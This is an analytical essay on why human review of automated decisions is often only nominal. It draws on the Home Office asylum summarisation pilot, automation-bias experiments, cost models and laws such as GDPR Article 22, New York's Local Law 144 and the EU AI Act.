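The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to an official. It uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to condense an interview transcript that can run to 50 pages or more. But the summary shapes how the official understands the claim, and if it leaves out a detail, the official cannot tell from the summary that the applicant mentioned it.

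The Home Office ran the pilot in two eight-week phases in 2024. The tool was used by 60 officials in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15 officials who worked without it. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found that a similar proportion were sound with and without the tool. None of the 11 officials interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions.

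This is less reassuring than it sounds, because technical specialists checked every summary before the officials received it and removed 9% of them for being inaccurate or missing information. The pilot therefore could not show whether officials would have caught the bad summaries themselves, which anyone relying on officials as a safeguard needs to know. The interviews don't help much either, since a person who has been steered by an omission can't be expected to notice it.

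The Home Office reports that six of the 26 officials who responded to a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. Officials also complained that the summaries did not cite the part of the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Without them, an official who doubts one sentence has to search the whole transcript, which makes checking more work, just as a compulsory explanation makes rejecting a recommendation more work.

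The time saving is ambiguous for the same reason. The 23 minutes could mean that officials read the transcript faster because the summary had already oriented them, as several of them said, or that they read less of it.

In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked about the accuracy and error rates of AI in asylum casework. The minister, Norris (2026), repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% in *Asylum*. The tool went live on 27 April. Asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching officials, Norris answered the next day that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document, and that the department was still setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback. He did not mention specialists checking each summary first. If the live tool has no such check and still fails at the pilot's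 9% rate, 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000 would reach an official, and only the official's reading of the transcript could catch the error before the decision.

It is unclear who those errors would affect. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but said the pilot was too small to test other characteristics fully. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a campaign paper, argues that omissions may affect cases in opaque and unpredictable ways. That is a fair description of the risk, but the pilot did not measure any resulting harm.

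Sometimes reviewers see an error but cannot correct it. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced a border information system with Helios. A dedicated team had corrected wrong records in real time under the old system. After the change, border staff had to report errors to whoever owned the original data, but they had no proper channel for doing so and were told to leave personal information out of their reports. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that, as a result, staff sent 87 correction requests in ten days to the old team, which could no longer change the records. After the Home Office set up a temporary reporting system, staff raised more than 6,500 incidents by March 2026, and the department removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

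Helios is a watchlist rather than a scoring tool, and the border officer's problem differs slightly from the asylum official's. Still, an officer who spots a wrong record and clears a traveller today may find that a colleague stops the same traveller next month because of the same record. Staff who learn that reporting errors achieves nothing have less reason to look for them.

### Automation bias

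Besides these practical reasons, psychologists have studied automation bias, which may lead people to approve a wrong output even when they have enough time and the right information. A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers have this bias. If only 2% of a system's adverse recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 98%, so the bias can show only in how reviewers handle the wrong 2%.

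In a founding experiment from aviation research, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and others had only the instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and they carried out wrong recommendations that the instruments in front of them contradicted. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

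Reviewers in an office can make both mistakes. They make the first when they look only at the cases the system has flagged, and the second when they approve a wrongful rejection even though the CV contradicts the score. But a benefits office is very different from a flight simulator, and an instrument reading is easier to interpret than a person's employment history.

Public administration researchers have since looked for the effect in decisions about people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction about the teachers along with other information that cast doubt on it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

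The first experiment, with 605 participants, found no automation bias, meaning that people were no more likely to follow advice from the algorithm than from the expert. The second, with 904 participants, found the same. It also varied whether the advice matched an ethnic stereotype, and participants were more likely to follow advice that did. The researchers call this selective adherence. It was about equally strong whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

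Only the third experiment involved officials, with 1,345 taking part. It again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That's plausible, though the officials may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or guessed what the study was about. Selective adherence therefore appeared only in the second experiment, and it is a mistake to cite it as a finding about officials.

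The experiments that found no evidence of automation bias compared deference to a machine with deference to a human expert. People who follow both too readily would show no difference, so the finding does not mean that reviewers scrutinise the recommendations they receive. It suggests that whether a recommendation comes from a machine may matter less than the flight simulator results imply. A person facing a wrongful rejection is no better off with an official who defers to everybody than with one who defers only to software.

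Where selective adherence occurs, reviewers catch some errors and let others through depending on whom the errors concern, whereas pure automation bias would make them miss errors of every kind at a similar rate. An organisation that measured only d, the overall share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, could report a respectable figure even if its reviewers missed many of the errors affecting one group.

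In the more recent *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Among other things, they varied whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it. Participants who had to supply corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. This is the nearest thing to an experimental test of the imbalance that Privacy International alleges in IPIC, and the result is what the group would predict. However, the participants were not officials, no one's liberty was at stake, and correcting an error is more work than explaining a rejection. The study also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who were enthusiastic about it.

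In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) criticises earlier research for concentrating on people's cognitive limits and neglecting the circumstances in which they work. From the Polish material, she identifies influences on oversight from policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Her criticism seems right to the extent that laboratory experiments usually give every participant the same time, screen and instructions, which are what differ most between workplaces.

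### Why some reviewers approve more than others

A cause that is equally strong everywhere cannot explain why review differs between organisations. In Poland, job centres in nearly 350 towns and cities worked under the same law and used the same software, with the same green reminder and the same demand for a written justification. These shared features help to explain why overrides were rare nationally, but not why offices behaved differently.

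Offices used the system differently. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was effectively final in many areas, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Niklas describes the same three uses in *Profiling the unemployed*, but he also wrote the AlgorithmWatch account, so the two sources are not independent. AlgorithmWatch gives no override rates for individual offices. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska trace the reluctance to override partly to working conditions and to local managers, who stood between the ministry's policy and the counsellors. The EDPS's account of local managers is consistent with this.

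The national statistics contain a rough clue about how uneven the overriding was. With 234 people per counsellor and a rate of 0.58%, the average counsellor would have changed about 1.36 profiles in one pass through the caseload. If every counsellor had been equally inclined to override, the chance of having done so at least once would be

1 − e^(−1.36) ≈ 0.74

so about 74% of counsellors should have changed at least one profile. In fact 49.3% had. The shortfall suggests that a minority did much of the overriding, as one would expect if some offices or individuals felt free to disagree and others did not. The calculation is fragile, because a caseload is not the same as the number of profiles completed, and if counsellors had averaged only 117 profiles each the gap would vanish. Unequal caseloads would also produce some of it.

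Of the causes in this section, time per case probably varies most. It depends on staffing and the number of cases, both of which can change within a week when a vacancy attracts more applicants than expected. The information on the screen also varies, as does how difficult it is to disagree with the system, which depends on the design of the form and on what managers say to reviewers who override it. The deployer, or the developer acting for it, makes the choice in each case, and two organisations with equally conscientious staff can have very different values of r.

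These differences are harder to explain by automation bias. If it is a general human tendency, it limits even a well-run review, but it does not explain why one employer's reviewers read the red candidates' files while another's skip them. It could contribute indirectly. An organisation may catch fewer errors if it assigns enthusiasts for the software to check it, and a recent scandal may have made the Dutch officials more careful. But a reviewer with 42 seconds could approve a recommendation simply for lack of time, without any psychological bias. The most direct remedy for the deployer in the opening example is to hire and pay the other 67 reviewers.

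## Why do organisations settle for nominal review?

The deployer with 3,000 adverse recommendations a day would have to pay for 67 more reviewers, but most of the benefit would go to the people its software had wrongly rejected.

### Who pays and who gains

A simple model shows how far the two sides' interests can diverge. It is only an illustration, and all the amounts are invented. Reviewing one adverse recommendation properly costs the organisation c (here a sum of money, not a number of cases). The review catches an error with probability e × d, the share of adverse recommendations that are wrong times the share of wrong ones that a reviewer catches. An uncaught error costs the organisation L and the person P. The average gain from one review is then

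- for the organisation: e × d × L − c
- for both together: e × d × (L + P) − c

Suppose that 10% of decisions are wrong (e), a reviewer catches 60% of errors (d) and each review costs £10 (c). An uncaught error costs the organisation £50 (L) and the person affected £1,000 (P). Each review then has a 6% chance of catching an error. On average, it saves the organisation £3, which is less than the review costs, but it saves the organisation and the person £63 in total.

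At these prices, the organisation breaks even on careful review only if a third of its adverse recommendations are wrong. If the savings to the people affected are counted too, the break-even error rate is 1.6%. Between those two rates, careful review is worth its cost overall, but the organisation has no financial reason to provide it. With 3,000 cases a day, it would spend £30,000 a day to save itself £9,000, while 180 people would each avoid a £1,000 loss.

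The model leaves out correct recommendations that reviewers overturn. If reviewers overturn 5% of correct recommendations, and each mistake costs £50, the organisation's saving per review falls from £3 to 75p.

Organisations rarely publish figures like these, so the claim that cost leads them to nominal review is inferred from their incentives rather than documented. The Dutch Data Protection Authority draws a similar inference in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document. It warns that an organisation's interest in faster and cheaper decisions can hinder proper review, and that daily targets can leave reviewers too little time. It gives the hypothetical example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to find for the policyholder too often. The example suggests that L can be negative, which the model has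 not so far allowed for. An insurer that wrongly refuses a £1,000 claim keeps the £1,000 unless the customer challenges the refusal, so it would lose money by catching the error even if the review were free.

### One tool, several organisations

L depends on the organisation as well as the tool. It is the direct loss from a wrong decision, such as a good customer going elsewhere, plus the expected cost of complaints. In the first example, the direct loss might be £20. If 2% of wronged people complain successfully and each successful complaint costs £1,500, complaints add £30, which gives the £50 used above.

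The organisations below all use the same tool, with the same 10% error rate and equally good reviewers.

| Organisation | Cost of a review | Loss per error | Saved per review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer, few complaints | £10 | £50 | £3.00 | No |
| Small employer with spare staff time | £2 | £50 | £3.00 | Yes |
| Lender that loses £220 in business with each error | £10 | £250 | £15.00 | Yes |
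| Lender with a 20% rate of successful complaints | £10 | £320 | £19.20 | Yes |

How much an organisation gives up by reviewing decisions depends on its caseload. A small employer whose staff have a quiet afternoon loses very little by having them read 20 files, while a large one has to hire people or delay decisions. A sudden rush of applicants can put the small employer in the same position.

The model predicts that organisations will review decisions least where the people affected are least likely to complain, perhaps because they don't know that software assessed them or can't afford a dispute. For example, a job applicant rejected in a two-line email poses almost no financial risk to the employer, however much the rejection harms the applicant.

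The model also predicts that an organisation will review some recommendations but not others. Suppose that 40% of adverse recommendations just below a threshold are wrong, but only 3% of those far below it. If a review saves the organisation £12 on average near the threshold and 90p further down, a £10 review is worth paying for only near the threshold. Similarly, the hiring manager in the ICO's example reads the answers of some amber candidates but no red ones. However, the ICO did not study employers' costs, and the manager may have been short of time.

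### When the tool improves

Even an organisation that pays for careful review may not get it. When a recommendation is correct, a reviewer who reads the file and one who clicks straight away produce the same result, so the manager can't easily tell them apart. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on a resulting problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which motivating people to check the software becomes more expensive as it gets more reliable. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* attributes this to workers putting in less effort because they calculate that a careful check is unlikely to find anything.

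For example, suppose that reading a file carefully costs a reviewer £2 worth of effort and that the employer pays a bonus for each error caught. With a 6% chance of catching one, the bonus has to exceed £33 to make the effort worthwhile. If the developer improves the tool until only 1% of adverse recommendations are wrong, the chance falls to 0.6% and the bonus has to exceed £333, far more than the £50 that an error costs the organisation. (Professional pride and fear of dismissal also motivate people, so real reviewers may need less.)

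Organisations could address this by planting errors in the review queue. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest measuring how many such errors reviewers detect. If planted errors made up 5% of the queue, reviewers would face an error rate of about 6% and the necessary bonus would fall to about £56.

Still, a more accurate tool harms fewer people, and nominal review does not always leave society worse off. At an error rate of 1%, a £10 review saves the organisation and the person only £6.30 between them. Reviewing every case would cost more than it saved, and a good appeal process might be a better use of the money. That conclusion depends heavily on P. If a wrong decision means someone loses their home rather than £1,000, careful review is worth paying for even at a very low error rate.

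### Developers and deployers

When one company builds the tool and another uses it, neither controls everything that good review requires. The developer decides what appears on the dashboard, whether a reviewer can correct the data, and how many clicks it takes to disagree with the tool's output. The deployer decides how many reviewers to employ and what to tell them.

Developers and deployers can also blame each other. If a developer sells a score as decision support and a deployer rejects everyone below a threshold, the developer can say it never intended that use. The deployer can reply that it bought a professional product and had a manager approve every result. The ICO's recruitment work documents both sides of this arrangement.

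Suppose a developer could double d from 30% to 60% by linking each part of a score to the evidence behind it. In the first example, this would be worth £31.50 per reviewed case to the deployer and the person together, but the deployer's share would be only £1.50. A deployer whose staff only click "approve" would gain nothing. Deployers therefore have little reason to pay extra for the feature. The developer bears the cost of neither the errors nor the reviewers, so it will probably build whatever its customers ask for.

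Deployers may also lack the power to ask developers for a system that supports proper review. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises responses to the regulator's consultation from public bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics. Respondents asked whether deployers are entitled to set requirements for a system's development, or must accept an outside developer's choices even where these limit what a reviewer can do. The summary gives no names or counts, so it is evidence that people who work with these systems worry about the problem, but not of how often it occurs.

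Divided responsibility can't be the whole explanation. An organisation that builds its own tool still saves only £3 from a £10 review.

### What a nominal reviewer is worth

An organisation may settle for nominal review if careful review costs more than it saves. Having no reviewer would be cheaper still, but a reviewer's click to approve a decision costs only a few pence and can be worth much more to the organisation. Several laws are more lenient on decisions in which a human took part, and the reviewer's involvement also provides reassurance.

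In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, so permitting an algorithm on condition that a human oversees it allows flawed tools into use while reassuring officials and the public that someone has dealt with the flaws. If an agency distrusts a tool enough to want staff to override it often, Green argues, it should fix the tool or stop using it.

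Green's main example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it required a list of warnings to accompany each score. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this reasoning unstable, because a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway is pointless. To improve sentences, the score must sometimes change them, and then the court has to defend the score itself.

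An algorithm that only gives a decision-maker a number offers less than a second doctor, who examines the patient. A defender of the court could still argue that, like a second medical opinion, a second source of information can be useful even when it usually confirms a decision. Green reports that the Austrian Public Employment Service promoted its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

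The judgment and the Austrian statements are on the public record, but Green is inferring that human oversight policies lead agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. The inference is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing agencies with and without such policies, and his survey of policy texts does not do that.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for promoting a system as having a "human in the loop" without disclosing how little the human does. They also object to the loop metaphor. A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, because its sensors send information to a person who sends instructions back. A system that rejects a job applicant has no such return path, and the phrase doesn't specify what the person sees or can change. They recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and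 what evidence there is of it. If there is no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing.

The paper is conceptual and contains no new data. It proposes surveys and workplace observation to find out what people "in the loop" do, and until that work is done, nobody can say how common humanwashing is. The word also implies intent, but most of the employers in the ICO's study seem to have believed that their managers were making the decisions.

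Research by Ben Wagner, quoted by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, gives more direct evidence that reviewers can be employed for appearance. Wagner looked at moderators on a large social network who had a few seconds for each post that an algorithm had flagged. He concluded that the company seemed to employ them partly to suggest human agency where there was very little. This is still an interpretation of the company's motives, based on how it organised the work.

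### Where the blame lands

A nominal reviewer can also take the blame when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure over which they had limited control.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on an indirect reading. It was wrong, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the design of the control room, or to the managers who had left a recurring blockage unrepaired.

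Her account of the 2009 Air France crash applies more closely to office software. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the machine is not at fault under the rules, so the blame falls on the pilot. The makers of a scoring tool with an "override" button have a similar defence, because they can always blame a wrong score on the reviewer who approved it.

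Elish acknowledges several limits to the idea. She writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and does not claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known that it was malfunctioning, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation, by which time the manufacturer had the blame. She expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, whereas most wrongful rejections and refusals come to light slowly, if at all, and often nobody is blamed for them.

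A wrongful arrest can make the news, though. Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies, not the detective, had put it into use. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but argues that disciplining them left the decision to deploy the system unexamined.

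If blame does move to reviewers in this way, the organisation has less reason to pay for better review. Suppose disciplining a reviewer lets the organisation settle a complaint for £500 instead of £1,500. In the first example, L falls from £50 to £30, and a careful review saves the organisation £1.80 instead of £3. This is an inference from the model, and none of Elish's or Green's cases measures it.

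The reviewers themselves may not feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each participant with six, four, two or one possible actions, and everyone could also reject them all. After a crash, participants with one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The participants with one option did not hold the developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility disappeared. Across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. An office reviewer who can only approve or halt a decision is in much the same position as the participants with one option. But this was a game with no real consequences, and the study did not cover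 the responsibility of the organisation that deployed the drone.

### Is a responsible human still needed?

The main objection to dropping nominal review and letting the software decide is that people who want to contest a decision need a human to contest it with. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold a machine to account in the same way. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that public bodies must attribute responsibility for every outcome to a human, whatever software they use. That human must both fear punishment and have the discretion to act differently, whereas someone in a moral crumple zone fears punishment but lacks the discretion.

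This answers the case for removing people altogether, but it does not justify nominal review, in which the reviewer has little discretion. It is also consistent with Green, who objects that accountability falls on the wrong people. A benefit claimant has an interest in having both an official who can correct the decision and someone senior, who may be a different person, to answer for the threshold, the staffing and the choice of tool.

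Respondents to the Dutch consultation made similar proposals. Several asked how to keep responsibility for the whole process from falling on the reviewer, since errors often result from wider choices. Some warned that a reviewer's involvement can legitimise a system while making it harder to hold anyone to account. One recommended that larger organisations name a senior person responsible for the process. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also records a suggestion that reviewers be able to log their disagreement with the algorithm. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise call for one named owner of a system's safety, along with a minimum budget for review. None of these sources tests whether such appointments improve review. Under the model, naming a senior owner helps only if the consequences of errors then reach someone who can hire reviewers; an owner with no control over staffing could become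 another person to blame.

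## What does the law require of human reviewers?

Except in the narrow case of identifying people from their biometric data, none of the laws below fixes r directly, for example by requiring someone to read the whole file before every rejection. Some apply only when no person took part in the decision, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a person to the process. Others require oversight whatever that person's role is, but let the organisation decide how much. A few tie the amount of review to the harm a decision can do, or to how heavily the organisation relied on the software.

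### Rules that apply only when no human decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice this is a ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

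None of this applies if a person makes the decision, but European data protection authorities warned in their joint guidelines of 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". They expect much the same of a reviewer as the ICO does, but set no minimum time per case.

Suppose that a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. A proper review costs £10 and catches 60% of errors, while a click costs 5p. If the lender openly lets the software decide, it has to offer human intervention, and 50 people ask for it. (All of these numbers are invented.)

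| Arrangement | Cost of review | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Proper review of every refusal | £10,000 | 60 |
| Software decides, and 50 people ask for a review | £500 | 3 |
| A manager clicks on every refusal | £50 | 0 |

The arrangement in the middle row would correct more than three wrong refusals if wrongly refused people were more likely to ask for a review. The one in the last row is the cheapest, but it corrects none. It is also unlawful, because a click is not meaningful involvement and the lender has offered none of the safeguards. The lender still keeps its savings until someone finds out what the manager was doing.

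Article 22 was also weak when one company produced a score and another acted on it. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

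The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how the score worked.

The Court did not define how strong the reliance has to be. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. That is good evidence of reliance but not proof, because lenders who read every file carefully would also refuse almost everyone with a low score if the score were nearly always right. By the Court's reasoning, a developer of hiring software might be making decisions itself if its customers reject everyone with a low score. British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

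The UK has since relaxed its version of the rule. Most of the changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's article *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, an organisation can let software make significant decisions on almost any lawful basis, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

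This could reduce nominal review, because an employer that wants the speed of automation can now openly use the option in the middle row of the table, without claiming that a manager decides. But having a manager click to approve each automated decision still takes less work than providing the four safeguards, and an applicant whom a manager has supposedly rejected gets none of them.

The human's role matters more because the ICO reads the other conditions broadly. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* says that the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision". *New ICO guidance on ADM*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the draft guidance lists discriminatory offers and dynamic pricing among decisions that may be significant. An organisation will therefore struggle to argue that its software makes no decision, or only a trivial one, and to avoid the rules it will have to show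 that a person was meaningfully involved. Article 22A requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations defining meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

Employers had expected the ICO to settle the details by now. Mondaq reported that final guidance would follow in the summer of 2026, but *Technology*, the ICO's list of guidance in development, later gave "Winter 2026". *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November, as did the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* later that month. At the start of December 2026, organisations therefore had only draft guidance on the new law. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the ICO will withdraw the previous guidance only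 when the new version is final.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and so will the ICO in enforcement. Ordinary guidance creates no such duty. The code could address a problem raised in the ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

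California's privacy regulator has written a test of human involvement into binding rules. Its regulations on automated decision technology cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply when a business uses software to replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it, which means using the output without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must:

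- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A manager who glances at a red score fails the second condition. A business without a reviewer who meets the conditions must notify people before it uses the software, explain its use on request, and in many cases let them opt out. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so it is too early to know whether the second condition changes how reviewers work.

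### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test of what happens when the human's role determines whether a law applies, because employers have had to comply since July 2023 and several groups have checked whether they do. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, which covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), such as software that scores job applicants. DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* states that an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit and notices to candidates. The audit must be less than a year old when the employer uses the tool, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

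The law does not require anyone to review an application. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and the CV 25%, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the law no longer applies, although the score still decides the outcome for many candidates. Most employers do not use explicit weights. A hiring manager who looks at a score and a CV can sincerely say that the score did not count for more than the CV. The employer itself judges whether the score counted for more, and does not have to report that judgment to anyone.

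*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit. Some of the other 373 may not have used a scoring tool, and others may have used one and decided that it fell outside the definition. From the outside, these employers look the same as one that ignored the law. The paper calls this situation "null compliance", because the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation.

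The published audits may also be an unusually flattering sample. An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Nearly all the ratios in the audits the students found were above 0.8. The tools could be selecting groups at similar rates, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it. The study cannot separate these explanations. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could rank older or disabled applicants last and still pass.

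In a later search, Metaxa (2025) and co-authors collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total. They report extensive difficulty finding the documents and extracting the data. An applicant who wanted to check a single employer would face some of the same difficulties and would have no research team to help.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of DCWP's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had looked at 32 companies and identified one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144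 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. If DCWP's one was among the 17, it caught at most 6% of them.

DCWP received two complaints in those two years, which is unsurprising because applicants learn about the software from the notice, and employers that consider themselves exempt don't send one. Complaints will therefore mostly concern employers that have already accepted that the law applies to them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted most of the auditors' recommendations. More proactive checks should catch missing or defective audits, but an inspector would still have to work out how much weight a manager gave to a score.

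### Duties that apply whatever the human's role

The EU's AI Act avoids much of this problem by classifying systems according to their purpose. Its high-risk category includes tools for hiring and dismissing workers, assessing credit, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits, along with many uses in policing and migration. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that an employment tool may be high-risk even when a human formally makes the final decision.

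Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
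- stop the system safely.

Most of these abilities depend on the screen and the software, so the developer is responsible for providing them. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the developer of a benefits system leaves out the evidence behind a score, the agency can at least point to a legal duty that the developer has breached. It could not do so under a rule about who made the decision.

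Neither article specifies how many cases a person must review, or for how long. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A reviewer with 42 seconds per case might well lack "necessary support", but an authority would have to argue the point. The only fixed number applies to systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest.

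A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human to assess. The developer decides whether the exemption applies and must document that judgment. Systems that profile people cannot qualify, so the maker of a suitability score should not be able to use the exemption. Software that summarises files could more plausibly qualify, even though a summary that omits something can also influence a reviewer.

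The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. In December 2026, therefore, no authority can penalise a developer or deployer for breaching either article.

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It goes further than the AI Act on the decisions that hurt them most. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. A worker who asks for a review must get a substantiated written reply within two weeks.

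The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection would have mattered to the Polish counsellors who feared repercussions if they changed a profile. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

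The directive does not define what taking a decision involves, so the "human being" who takes it could still be someone who approves 500 suspensions a day. A court could read this rule together with the requirement for enough competent staff, which would make that workload hard to defend. There is no enforcement record yet because EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some will probably be late.

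Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets out US federal agencies' duties for high-impact AI. These duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision, but agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. They must provide training, appeals, and human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable" for the use. Where appropriate, they must also give the people affected timely human review. The memorandum is less specific than the AI Act about what a reviewer must be able to do. Depending on what it considers suitable, an agency could comply by having one official read every file or an engineer watch a monthly error rate.

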